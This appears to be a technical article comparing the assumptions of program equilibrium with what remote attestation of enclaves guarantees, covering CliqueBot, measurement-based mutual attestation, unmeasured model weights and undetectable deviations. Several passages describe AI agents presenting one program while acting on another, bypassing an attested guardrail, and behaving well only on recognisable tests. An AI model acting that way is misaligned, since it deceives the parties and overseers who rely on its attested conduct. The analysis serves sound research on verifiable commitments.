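# How closely remote attestation matches the assumptions of program equilibrium

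## Program games and attested programs

Program equilibrium is a game theory concept for situations in which players act through computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing. Its best-known consequence concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect if they play only once. If they submit such programs, they can cooperate even in a single game, and neither has a reason to switch to a different program.

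Remote attestation is a computer security technique in which a processor signs a statement about the code it is running, and someone at a distant machine checks the signature. Among existing hardware techniques, it comes closest to letting one machine prove to another which program it runs. The theory of program equilibrium needs roughly this kind of proof, because its theorems about readable programs don't help a player whose opponent shows one program and runs another.

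### The Prisoner's Dilemma with additive payoffs

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gains 3 if the other cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates itself. Let c₁ be 1 if player 1 cooperates and 0 if it defects, and define c₂ likewise for player 2. Then player 1 receives 3c₂ − c₁ and player 2 receives 3c₁ − c₂. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such payoffs additively separable, meaning that each payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's action. Some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma lack this property, because the usual definition fixes only the order of the four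 payoffs, while the additive form also requires that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by the same amount whatever the other player does.

Here, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1, so each player does better by defecting, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 2.

The formula also works for probabilities. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is 3q − p. If player 1 switches from certain cooperation to certain defection, it gains 1 but loses 3x, where x is the resulting fall in player 2's probability of cooperating. The switch therefore raises player 1's expected payoff when x is below one third and lowers it when x is above one third. (This threshold is arithmetic on the payoffs, not a published theorem.) In the ordinary one-shot game x is zero, because player 2 acts without seeing what player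 1 does. To sustain full cooperation in this game, a mechanism must make x at least one third.

### Program games

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has players choose programs instead of actions. Each player submits a program written in an agreed language. Each program receives the other's text and outputs an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs as in the table above. The game that defines these actions and payoffs, here the Prisoner's Dilemma, is the base game, and the game of choosing programs is the program game. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

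*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses notation that helps to show where the new equilibria come from. In this notation, run(A‖B) is the action that program A outputs when it reads program B. If player 1 submits A and player 2 submits B, their actions are run(A‖B) and run(B‖A). If player 1 replaces A with A′, the actions become run(A′‖B) and run(B‖A′). A player who changes its program changes its own action and also the text that the other program reads, so the other player's action can change too. In the base game, a deviation changes only the deviating player's action.

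Tennenholtz's example is a one-line program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Later writers call it CliqueBot. It is an equilibrium for both players to submit CliqueBot. When they do, each copy compares the two texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so each player receives 2.

If player 2 submits any other program, player 1's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects, so c₁ = 0. Player 2's payoff is then 3 × 0 − c₂, which is 0 if its new program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 2. This is true however clever the new program is, because any change to the text triggers defection. The game is symmetric, so player 1 cannot gain by deviating either. Here x is 1, three times the threshold for cooperation.

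For this to work, a program must be able to refer to its own text. Tennenholtz takes this ability from John von Neumann's design for the stored-program computer, in which a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare.

The program game has bad equilibria as well as good ones. Duclaux and colleagues point out that two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee that the players will cooperate.

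### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result, which uses the concept of a minmax value. A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. In the game above, it is 0 for both players. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by always defecting, but no lower, because player 1 can always defect too.

The theorem covers any finite base game. Payoffs are possible in program equilibrium exactly when they give every player at least its minmax value and the players could produce them with independent, possibly randomised, strategies. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games.

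The proof generalises CliqueBot. Both players submit the same program, which contains an agreed strategy and a punishment strategy for each role. The punishment holds the other player to its minmax value. If the other program's text matches its own, the program plays the agreed strategy for its role, and otherwise it plays the punishment. A player who deviates can expect at most its minmax value, which is no more than the agreement gives it.

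Tennenholtz does not work this out for the payoffs used here, but the calculation is short. With cooperation probabilities p and q, the players expect 3q − p and 3p − q. Both numbers have to be at least 0, so neither player may cooperate more than three times as often as the other. Mutual cooperation meets this condition, but so does an agreement under which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates one time in three, which gives player 1 exactly 0 and player 2 about 2.67. A folk theorem therefore allows very lopsided agreements as well as fair ones. In general, players who share a source of random numbers can reach average payoffs that independently randomising players cannot. Sharing makes no difference in this game because the payoffs are additive, which makes expected payoffs linear in p and q, and independent randomisation already reaches every average of the four cells.

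The idea of having players submit programs instead of actions is older than Tennenholtz's paper. Cooper and colleagues name McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998) as forerunners.

CliqueBot has a well-known weakness: it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If two players write the same program with slightly different text, their programs defect against each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, considers the equilibrium between exact copies too fragile to expect in practice, and proposes a program that usually does whatever the other program would do against it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that cooperate once they find a proof that the other will.

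### What the theory takes for granted

All of these results rest on assumptions about how programs are chosen, read and run. Few people list these assumptions because they are natural on a single trusted computer, but they should be listed when the programs run on the players' own machines.

The players choose their programs simultaneously and cannot change them afterwards. Each program can read the others when it runs, but no player sees another player's program before submitting their own.

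In a program game, each program reads the other's full code, which Duclaux and colleagues call a strong assumption. They argue that in most practical settings, players have only partial access to one another. For example, a deployed AI model may answer queries without exposing its weights, or two agents may know little more than that they come from the same company.

In a program game, the code that a program reads is the code that acts. Tennenholtz's model guarantees this because both programs sit on one shared computer, which executes the same file that the other program inspects. He adds that this computer need not have the authority to carry out the actions the programs select, which is important when the programs no longer share a computer. The model assumes that both actions then happen in parallel.

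Program equilibrium assumes that the program always runs and returns an action, so every author has to deal with programs that loop forever. Tennenholtz restricts his language to programs without loops and gives a very bad payoff to a player whose program is faulty. Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome undefined if the programs do not halt. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs in which every program halts against every other. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) allows general computation but discounts payoffs according to the time the programs take. All of these treatments deal with badly written programs, but none includes a player who can switch the computer off.

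The program's only input is the other program. It receives no messages from its owner and no outside facts that somebody could misreport.

The program's execution is deterministic or uses honest randomness. Tennenholtz's programs output a probability for each action, and the player's action is drawn from those probabilities. Cooper and colleagues give each program a sequence of independent random numbers as input. Critch and colleagues contrast Tennenholtz's model with a related one by Kalai and colleagues, in which the submitted devices are deterministic and the people who choose them may randomise. No version lets a player look at the result of a random draw and ask for another.

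### Proposals to use hardware

The suggestion that hardware might stand in for the shared computer comes from research on cooperation between AI systems. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) treat the inability to make credible promises as one of the main causes of failed cooperation. They observe that a conditional commitment by one player is enough to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs above, if player 1 is bound to cooperate exactly when player 2 does, player 2 gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and so will cooperate. They list trusted hardware as one way to create such a commitment, along with cryptographic protocols and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). They claim that these technologies let agents delegate increasingly sophisticated commitments to machines, including commitments that depend on events, without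 a central authority to enforce them. The claim takes up a few sentences of a long survey, which does not compare what the hardware guarantees with what a theorem about program games requires.

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) note that much work on cooperative AI assumes agents can credibly commit to running certain source code, and they doubt that the results hold under real incentives. One of their examples is a group of learning algorithms that use the opponent's parameters and therefore need proof that the opponent really runs the parameters it reported. If a mediator supplies the proof, an agent can bribe the mediator to misreport, and no single agent can show that anybody cheated.

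Their remedy is a family of "decentralized commitment devices", but their argument relies on cryptographic proofs and smart contracts, so it supports the hardware proposal only indirectly. They acknowledge that, as of 2023, a cryptographic guarantee that a neural network about the size of GPT-2 had run correctly made inference 10 to 20 times slower. Attestation looks attractive by comparison. In *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, Pass, Shi and Tramèr describe a protocol in which the amount of cryptography stays constant however long the program runs, because the program runs as ordinary code on the protected processor.

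### One attestation from launch to check

An enclave is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory and execution the hardware protects from the machine's owner. The host is the rest of the machine and the person or firm that operates it. In a program game, the host is usually the player who stands to gain from cheating. Relying on an enclave is therefore riskier than in the usual commercial setting, where a customer rents one from a cloud company that has little interest in the result.

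Suppose player 1 claims to run CliqueBot on its own machine, and player 2 wants evidence.

1. Player 1 launches the program by loading it into an enclave. In the formal model of Pass and colleagues the processor responds with a random identifier for the new enclave. The host controls this step completely. It decides what to load, when to load it and how many times.
2. The processor takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and data that the host has loaded. A hash is a short string that changes completely if the input changes at all, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same one. The hardware controls this step. Player 1 chooses what the processor measures and has no say in the result.
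3. Player 2 sends a challenge, a random number that it uses only once. Without it, player 1 could present evidence from last week about a program that it has since shut down. Player 2 picks the number, and the host carries it to the enclave, or fails to.
4. The processor produces a quote, which is the measurement signed with a key rooted in the hardware. In the model of Pass and colleagues the host passes an input to the enclave, the program runs, and the processor signs the program together with its output. The program can copy the challenge into its output, and then the signature covers the challenge too. The hardware controls the signing. The host receives the quote and decides whether to pass it on.
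5. Player 2 checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, confirms that its own random number is there, and compares the measurement with the hash it expects for CliqueBot. This step belongs to player 2 alone.

If all of this succeeds, CliqueBot is now an attested program, meaning that it runs in an enclave and a quote has shown its measurement to player 2. Player 2 did not have to trust player 1, but it did have to trust the manufacturer, since anyone with the signing key could produce a valid quote for a program that never ran. It also had to trust that the enclave keeps its owner out. Pass and colleagues assume this in their model but explicitly do not claim it for any existing processor.

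Every message between player 2 and the enclave passed through player 1. Pass and colleagues describe the platform as an intermediary in every interaction with the trusted hardware. Encryption and signatures stop an intermediary from reading or forging messages, but it can still withhold them.

A program game needs this procedure to run in both directions, with the last step inside the enclaves, because CliqueBot is supposed to compare the programs itself. If player 1 did the checking, it could report a false mismatch to its own CliqueBot, which would then defect against a cooperating opponent despite being properly attested. So each program has to receive the other's quote as an input and verify it. The manufacturer's public key should be part of the program's measured code, because otherwise the host could supply a fake one.

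In the model of Pass and colleagues, the signature covers the program and its output but not its input. Player 2 can learn that CliqueBot ran and returned "defect", but not what input it received, unless the program was written to include the input in its output.

No published work appears to compare the assumptions of program games with the guarantees of attestation one by one. The table below makes this comparison, using the definitions above.

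| Assumption of the program game | What attestation supplies |
|---|---|
| The players choose programs simultaneously and irrevocably | Evidence that a certain program ran after a certain challenge. It imposes no order on the two launches, and the host can stop one program and launch another. |
| Each program reads the other's full code | A hash of the code. The other side sees the code itself only if the owner publishes it, and can then check it against the hash. |
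| The code read is the code that acts | A signature that ties an output to a program, if the hardware and the signing key are sound. Nothing ties the player's later conduct to that output. |
| The program always runs and returns an action | Nothing. The host can refuse to start the program, stop it midway or withhold its output. |
| The program's only input is the other program | Protection for the program once it has its input. The host delivers every input, and the signature covers an input only if the program repeats it in its output. |
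| Execution is deterministic or uses honest randomness | Protection against tampering during a run. The quality of the random numbers depends on their source, and nothing in the basic model stops the host from running the program again. |

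## What a code measurement tells the other program

A quote contains a hash of the other side's code, which a program can only compare with other hashes. Intel's enclaves use SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash regardless of the program's length. If two hashes are equal, the programs can be treated as identical. If they differ, the hashes alone don't reveal whether the difference is a corrected typo or an instruction to defect. This comparison is enough for some programs in the theory, but others need to read the other program's code.

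### Programs that need only the comparison

CliqueBot needs only the other program's measurement, not its text. It can get its own measurement from the processor, read the other from the other side's quote, and cooperate if the two match. Since nobody can feasibly find a second program with the same hash, every deviation still triggers defection, and x stays at 1.

Tennenholtz's folk theorem also holds under this change. In its proof, both players submit the same program, which uses the other program's text only to check whether the two match. Comparing measurements instead would not affect the rest of the argument, so having only hashes does not rule out any payoffs that the theorem allows. This is an inference from the proof, not a published result. The two copies must now be identical to the last byte, so the code cannot specify which player it acts for. Each copy must instead receive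 its role as an input from its host, include that role in its signed output, and punish a counterpart that claims the same role.

Programs that predict the other program's behaviour need more than a hash of its code. TitForTatBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study, runs the other program against an unconditional cooperator and copies the result, which it cannot do with only a hash. Programs that search for a proof of cooperation also need the other program's text. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, replace the comparison of texts with model checking, a method for automatically testing whether a finite-state system satisfies a logical formula. Their programs can cooperate without being copies of each other. They point out that the most natural improvement on CliqueBot, cooperating with any program that behaves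 the same way, is impossible in general because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

A player can read several other programs in advance, decide which ones to cooperate with and put their hashes on a list in its own program. At run time the program only has to check whether its opponent's hash is on the list. It will cooperate with more opponents than CliqueBot does, but it will defect against every program the player had not read.

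### From a hash to readable code

A program that needs the other program's text can accept it from anybody, even a hostile host, because it can check the text against the measurement. On Intel's enclave technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the loader copies a program into protected memory in pages of 4 kilobytes, and the processor updates the hash as each page arrives. *MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2022) describes one update for a page's position and access permissions, then eighty for its contents and their positions. Anyone who has the file can repeat this calculation on an ordinary computer. Loading the same pages in a different order gives a different measurement.

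This procedure yields machine code. That is enough for a program that only needs to run its counterpart, but a person, or a program that analyzes source code, has to connect the source with the measured file. One way is to compile the source and compare hashes. With ordinary builds, the hashes often differ even when the source is the same, because the compiler may write the date, a directory name or a library version into the file. The reader cannot tell from the hashes whether the difference comes from a timestamp or a hidden instruction. A reproducible build uses fixed versions of the compiler and libraries and controls everything else that affects the file, so that the same source gives the same bytes on every machine.

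Compilation also changes which differences between programs affect the measurement. In 1988, Howard wrote a BASIC program that could recognise its own text. Van der Hoek and his co-authors recall his observation that adding a few spaces turns a program into a different "type" of player. Compilers usually discard spaces, so sources that differ only in spacing can have the same measurement. But identical sources compiled with different versions of a compiler usually have different measurements.

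*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way. The system places a guardrail, a filter that checks what an AI agent does and says, inside an open-source wrapper program and runs the wrapper in an enclave. A user calculates the expected measurement from the public code and compares it with the one in the quote. When the researchers changed a line of the guardrail, the measurements differed in all ten trials. Verification took about 5 milliseconds. The guardrail and the agent took 25 to 38 per cent longer to run inside the enclave than outside it.

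A player who wants to keep its code private might instead prove that the code has a certain property. A checking program in an enclave could examine the private program and sign a statement that it has the property, so the other player would only have to read the checker. In *AGORA*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built such a service for machine code. Untrusted tools produce claims about what each instruction does, a small validator in an enclave checks those claims, and outsiders compete for a bounty by looking for faults in the logical conditions that remain. They implemented checks that a program stays inside its assigned memory and that it contains a defence against one hardware attack. They did not try to verify a property like "cooperates with every program that cooperates with it", which would be far harder. The guarantee also depends on enough honest bounty hunters taking part.

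### Two different programs that must recognise each other

Comparing the other program's measurement with one's own works only if the programs are identical. Two firms may well want to run different programs that each cooperate only with the other, and then each program needs the other's measurement. The host can't simply supply it because the host could cause a false mismatch, which is also why it can't do the checking.

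Writing the measurements into the code leads to a circle. Suppose that program 1 consists of some code C₁ followed by the measurement M₂ of program 2, while program 2 consists of C₂ followed by M₁. If H is the hash function, the two programs must satisfy

M₁ = H(C₁, M₂) and M₂ = H(C₂, M₁).

Inserting M₂ into program 1 changes M₁. Updating M₁ in program 2 then changes M₂, so the value in program 1 is wrong again. The developers could try to guess an M₁ that satisfies both equations, but each guess has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of success, and with a good hash function there is no better method than guessing.

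Programmers solved a similar problem for source code with quines, programs that print their own text. A quine stores a template with a gap and fills the gap with the template when it runs. It can't store a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Two different programs can use the same trick to build each other's text. Each carries the templates of both, C₁ and C₂, in a shared block of data, and attaches that block to the other's template to get the other's full text. An enclave could do this too and then hash the result, but it would have to carry a whole second program.

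Apache Teaclave's *Mutual Attestation*, the documentation of an open-source platform made up of several enclaves, describes how to avoid this circle by using outside auditors, who inspect the programs and sign the measurements of those they approve. Each enclave contains the auditors' public keys, which do not depend on any measurement. It receives the measurements and signatures at run time and checks the signatures before it serves any request. The auditors can therefore approve a new version of one program without anyone rebuilding the others. In a program game, however, an auditor could be bribed, like the mediator that Sun and colleagues warned about. If an auditor signs the measurement of a program that always defects, that program's owner receives 3 and the cooperating player receives −1.

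SGX offers a similar shortcut in which an enclave accepts any program signed by a particular developer. Chen and Zhang reject it because one old or compromised program with that signature could undermine all the others. The signature also gives no assurance about the program when the developer is the opponent.

The MAGE system needs no third party. It relies on how SHA-256 processes its input in order, carrying a short internal state from one block to the next. Anyone who has the state after the first part of a file, along with the rest of the file, can finish calculating the hash without seeing the first part.

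1. Each developer writes the program's own code, C₁ or C₂, and reserves an empty segment of the same size that the loader will load last.
2. Each developer calculates the hash up to the start of that segment. Call the resulting internal states S₁ and S₂. They depend only on C₁ and C₂.
3. The developers inspect each other's code and exchange the states, along with the number of bytes processed so far and the position of the reserved segment.
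4. Both fill their segments with exactly the same list A, which contains S₁, S₂ and the accompanying numbers. The programs are now C₁ followed by A and C₂ followed by A, and their measurements are final.
5. When program 1 runs, it reads S₂ from its own copy of A. It continues the hash from S₂, using A as the remaining input, because A is also what program 2 ends with. The result is M₂.
6. Program 1 compares this value with the measurement in program 2's quote. Program 2 does the same with S₁.

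Each program's code determines its hash state, the hash states make up the list, and a program's code and the list together determine its measurement. No step requires a finished measurement, so the construction is not circular. It is the shared block of the two quines, with each template reduced to a hash state. Each entry takes 48 bytes, so a 4-kilobyte page can hold entries for 85 programs. Chen and Zhang took 21.7 microseconds to derive one measurement on a laptop.

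MAGE extends CliqueBot to pairs of different programs, although it was not designed for games. Suppose program 1 cooperates exactly when the other program's measurement equals the M₂ it has derived, and program 2 does the same with M₁. If player 2 changes anything in C₂ or A after the exchange, its program's measurement no longer equals M₂, so program 1 defects and player 2 receives at most 0 instead of 2. The same holds for player 1. The pair is therefore an equilibrium with x equal to 1, as far as reading code is concerned.

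Chen and Zhang's method takes more preparation than CliqueBot, which only requires the players to agree on one public text. Both players have to finish most of their code and exchange states before either program is complete. If one program is corrected later, everyone has to rebuild. Chen and Zhang intend this, because a changed program should be inspected again, and it doesn't disadvantage a player who wants a binding commitment.

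### What the measurement leaves out

The code and data that the processor measures at launch make up all of CliqueBot, but in an AI agent they may be only a thin layer of software around a neural network, and most of what determines the agent's behaviour arrives after launch.

In the guardrail system of Jin and colleagues, the processor measures the wrapper and its guardrail before the developer loads the agent, so that the agent's prompts can stay secret. The measurement also leaves out the language model, which in their experiments was GPT-5.1 running on another company's servers. A user who checks the quote learns that a particular guardrail processed the answer but very little about the agent that produced it.

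| Part | Why the measurement can miss it | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | They are large or secret, and the program reads them from disk after launch. | Put their hash into the measured code and refuse to run if the loaded weights do not match. |
| Prompts | The owner supplies them at run time. | Build them in, or have the program hash them and add the hash to its signed output. |
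| Configuration | The host passes settings when it starts the program. | Fix the settings when building the program, as Teaclave does with its auditors' keys. |
| Code loaded later | To a measured interpreter or plug-in system, a new script is just data. | Forbid it, or accept only scripts whose hashes stand in the measured code. |
| Remote models and tools | They run on machines that the local processor cannot measure. | Run them inside the enclave, or demand a separate quote from the remote machine. |

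Most of these remedies use a hash to tie something outside the enclave to something inside it. For example, when a group has too many members, MAGE moves the long list to ordinary storage and keeps only a hash of it in the measured segment. A Merkle tree, which hashes pieces of data in pairs until a single hash remains, lets a program check one piece without reading all the others. Model weights could be handled the same way.

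The hash of the weights can be part of the measured code or the signed output. If it is in the code, every new set of weights changes the measurement, which suits two players who have agreed on everything in advance. If the program instead reports the hash in its output, many players can run different models in the same public wrapper, but the other side has to check the hash as well as the measurement. Either way, the program should check the weights against the hash inside the enclave before using them, and the host must not be able to swap them later.

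Including a model's weights in the measurement does not let the other player read them. If the owner publishes only the hash, the other player can confirm that the weights are the ones it tested last month, but it cannot find out what they do in a new situation.

Remote services are the hardest item in the table to resolve. The measured code can fix which service the program calls and which certificate it accepts, so an observer at least knows whose model gave the answer. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust the company that runs the service. They also warn that if a bug in the wrapper lets the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent can bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. They suggest accepting only prompts, and no executable code, after launch.

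### Deviations that the other program cannot see

An unmeasured part matters to the equilibrium if its owner can use it to change the program's action. Duclaux and colleagues provide a model for this, in which each program receives a belief instead of the other program's text. A belief assigns a probability to every program that the opponent might have submitted. A transparency map determines the belief each possible program produces, and τ₂(A) is the belief that player 2's program receives when player 1 submits A. Under full transparency, τ₂(A) gives probability 1 to A. If the map produces the same belief for every program, player 2's program gets no information about A, and the players are back to playing the base game.

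Player 1 has undetectable deviations if the following holds for every program A it might submit, every belief μ that its program might receive and every action b. There must be a program A′ such that

- τ₂(A′) = τ₂(A), so player 2's program receives the same belief as before, and
- A′ outputs b when it receives μ.

Player 1 can always play any action it likes by switching to a program that looks the same from outside. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, the pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises over programs, have exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the base game.

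Suppose that programs A and B are an equilibrium and play the actions a₁ and a₂. Let μ be the belief that A receives about B, and let b be player 1's best action in the base game against a₂. By assumption, there is a program A′ that looks like A and outputs b on μ. If player 1 submits A′ instead, B receives the same belief as before and still outputs a₂. The belief μ depends only on B, so A′ also receives μ and outputs b. Because A and B were an equilibrium, the switch cannot have raised player 1's payoff, so a₁ was already a best action against a₂. The same argument applies to player 2, so a₁ and a₂ are an equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, two programs that always play their parts of a base-game equilibrium are an equilibrium under any transparency map.

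The definition implies that every group of programs that look alike to the opponent must contain at least one program for each action. If a measurement distinguishes all programs from one another, each group contains only one program, so no player has undetectable deviations.

Suppose two agents each consist of a measured wrapper and unmeasured weights, and the wrapper passes the other agent's quote to the network and plays whatever the network returns. (Duclaux and colleagues do not discuss attestation, so what follows applies their argument rather than reporting it.) For any wrapper, some weights always return "defect" and others always return "cooperate", and the quote is the same for both. Both conditions of the definition hold, so the only pure equilibrium outcome is mutual defection, even though each player has a valid quote from the other.

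The theorem concerns pure equilibria and lets A′ depend on the belief it receives. Weights are worse because a single set can defect on every input, so the argument also covers players who randomise over their programs. The new program gains 1 whenever the old one would have cooperated, and the opponent's behaviour does not change (x is 0, in the terms used earlier).

Both players defect even if only one of them has the gap. Suppose that player 1's weights are unmeasured and player 2's program is completely measured. By the first half of the proof, player 1 defects in every pure equilibrium. If player 2's program cooperated, player 2 would receive −1, whereas a program that always defects would give it at least 0. So player 2 also defects, and it gains nothing in this game by being the only transparent player.

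How much a code measurement tells the other program depends on whether the measured code chooses the action. If the measured wrapper compares measurements and chooses between cooperating and defecting, while the network only writes the accompanying messages, then changing the network's weights doesn't affect the action. The owner therefore has no undetectable deviation in this game, even though nobody has measured the network. A filter around the network gives weaker assurance. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the content-safety guardrail recognised 54 per cent of unsafe cases, and they note that a malicious developer can study an open-source guardrail and learn to get around it.

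Another possible substitute is to test the network from outside and refuse to cooperate with a model that fails. With the payoffs used here, the tests would have to lower the other side's probability of cooperation by at least one third whenever a player installs defecting weights. Duclaux and colleagues explain that this is difficult because a player who knows which inputs are tests can behave well on those and deviate on all others. Tests therefore deter defection only if the program cannot distinguish them from the real interaction. The researchers compare this problem with the worry that AI systems recognise when someone is evaluating them.

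### How much transparency cooperation needs

The theorem establishes little about cases between full transparency and none, so Duclaux and colleagues ran an experiment with the payoffs from the table at the beginning. They used eight programs: an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, TitForTatBot, three more that simulate the opponent, and two that search for proofs about it. Each program received a blurred belief about which of the eight it was facing. It cooperated if that belief gave a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of their identity. The researchers call α caution.

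The researchers made beliefs about the opponent's identity less certain in two ways. Behavioural signals make it hard to tell apart programs that act alike, where the distance between two programs is the number of opponents against which their actions differ. Syntactic signals make it hard to tell apart programs with similar source code, where the distance depends on how many edits turn one program's syntax tree into the other's. The researchers measured both kinds of signal by the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average, from 0 for no information to 1 for certainty. They then searched in steps of 0.01 for the lowest share at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

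| Caution | Threshold with behavioural signals | Threshold with syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Eight equally likely programs amount to 3 bits of uncertainty. At a caution of 0.5, a transparency level of 0.14 corresponds to 0.42 bits, roughly enough to narrow the eight candidates to six. At a caution of 0.8, the level of 0.48 for behavioural signals corresponds to 1.44 bits, roughly enough to narrow them to three. Programs that insist on certainty need full transparency with either signal.

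The researchers also simulated populations in which successful programs spread. Every population at or above each threshold ended in full cooperation, and none below it did, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium throughout. A few of the results assume a particular answer to an open problem about the length of certain proofs. If the other answer is correct, programs still cooperate at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

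These figures do not carry over directly to attestation. The blurred belief always gives the true opponent the highest probability, because only a program's distance to itself is zero. A program written to do so could therefore identify its opponent from the belief. This means that the programs in the experiment do not have undetectable deviations in the theorem's sense, and the thresholds show how a particular cautious rule handles a noisy signal.

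Missing measurements cause the opposite problem, in which average transparency is high but cooperation with some programs is still unsafe. Suppose that quotes identify six of eight equally likely programs exactly. The other two, one that cooperates and one that always defects, share a wrapper and differ only in unmeasured weights. One bit of uncertainty remains in two cases out of eight, so the average is a quarter of a bit out of 3, which gives a transparency level of about 0.92. Yet nobody can safely cooperate with the cooperative program in that pair, because its owner can replace it with the defector without changing the quote. The transparency level therefore matters less than whether a program and its most profitable replacement have the same quote.

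### Similarity scores and readable weights

Two agents that are not exact copies may still be similar, for example two versions of one model. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study games between such agents in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. Duclaux and colleagues describe these as games in which each program receives a single number measuring how similar the two programs are and uses it to choose the probabilities of its actions.

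Attestation does not supply a similarity score. Comparing two measurements can show only whether the programs are identical. An enclave that held both programs could calculate a score and sign it without revealing either text, but somebody would have to choose a good measure of similarity. Suppose player 2's program cooperates with a probability equal to the score. Full cooperation is then sustained only if every change that makes player 1's program defect lowers the score by at least one third. If player 1 can switch to defection with a change that lowers the score by only 0.05, then x is 0.05 and player 1 will make the change. A count of changed weights would be a poor measure, because a small edit to a network may reverse its decision.

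In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) treat the weights as the program. In their simplest model, each player chooses one number, θ₁ or θ₂, and player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Player 2's formula mirrors it. The coupling γ measures how strongly each program responds to the other's parameter. They prove that players who start near θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 and adjust their own parameters selfishly move towards cooperation if γ is above a threshold that depends on the payoffs, and towards defection if it is below.

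For the payoffs used here, their formula gives a threshold of 2/6, or one third. This is the familiar condition in a new form. A small increase in θ₁ raises player 1's probability of cooperating by some amount and player 2's by γ times that amount. Player 1 loses 1 per unit increase in its own probability and gains 3 per unit increase in player 2's, so it benefits when 3γ > 1.

The model assumes that each program has full access to the other's parameters. If the weights are unmeasured, a program has no reliable value to respond to, γ is in effect 0, and selfish learning leads to defection. Even full access doesn't guarantee cooperation. In experiments in which small networks also had to learn how to respond to the other player's parameters, they reached high joint payoffs when the researchers started them above the threshold, but they did not reliably learn coupling when they started with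 none.

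## Whether the attested program is the one that acts

In a program game, player 1's action is run(A‖B) by definition, so nobody can discard or replace the program's output before it takes effect. Outside the model, somebody has to carry out the action. When each player runs its own machine, that is probably the player itself, and a player that receives the output "cooperate" would earn 1 more by defecting.

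### A cooperative program on display

In a comment on *Proof of Collusion*, an essay about whether AI systems could use cryptography to make binding agreements with each other, Nisan Stiennon objected that an agent might not act according to the program it presents as its own. In his example, an AI agent writes a program called DUPOC, which cooperates exactly when the other side does, and presents it as its own source code. The other agent cooperates, and the first agent defects. The first agent has proved only that it possesses an agent with certain properties. Cooperation also requires a proof that the first agent and DUPOC are the same agent.

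Attestation alone doesn't prove that the attested program chooses the player's action. Player 1 can run CliqueBot in an enclave, show player 2 a valid quote, and then ignore CliqueBot's output and defect. Player 2's CliqueBot finds matching measurements and cooperates, so player 1 receives 3 instead of 2. Player 2's program observes the same thing it would have if player 1 had followed CliqueBot's output, so the deviation is undetectable and x is 0.

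Stiennon thinks that secure enclaves, secure boot (which lets a machine start only approved software), audits of chip factories and compact proofs about chip designs could together prove that A1 and A2 are the same. These measures could establish that a particular machine runs a particular program and nothing else. But player 1 may own a second machine. Player 2 needs to know that player 1 has no other way to act, and a quote is only evidence that a program ran somewhere. Player 2 can't search the world for other computers, so the practical solution is to set up the interaction in a way that makes another computer useless.

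### Transferring the resources to a new agent

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on decision theory, proposed that the two agents build a third one. They bargain until they agree on a joint decision algorithm, then build a new agent that implements it, with each side monitoring the construction. Finally, they transfer all their resources to the new agent and shut down.

He also described a simplified version as a game. Each player submits a string to a secure construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct string and uses the string as the machine's program. Each player can then transfer its resources to the machine built from its string, which from then on makes all of that player's moves. In Dai's proposed equilibrium, everyone submits the same program and transfers their resources to the machine that runs it. The program cooperates if everyone has done this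 and defects otherwise.

With the payoffs used here, both players then receive 2. If player 2 submits the agreed program but keeps its resources, the machine has only player 1's resources and defects on player 1's behalf. Player 2 then gets 0 if it defects and −1 if it cooperates. Submitting a different string doesn't help player 2 either, because the agreed program again finds that one player is missing. So x is 1, as with CliqueBot, even though neither player's program has to read the other's code.

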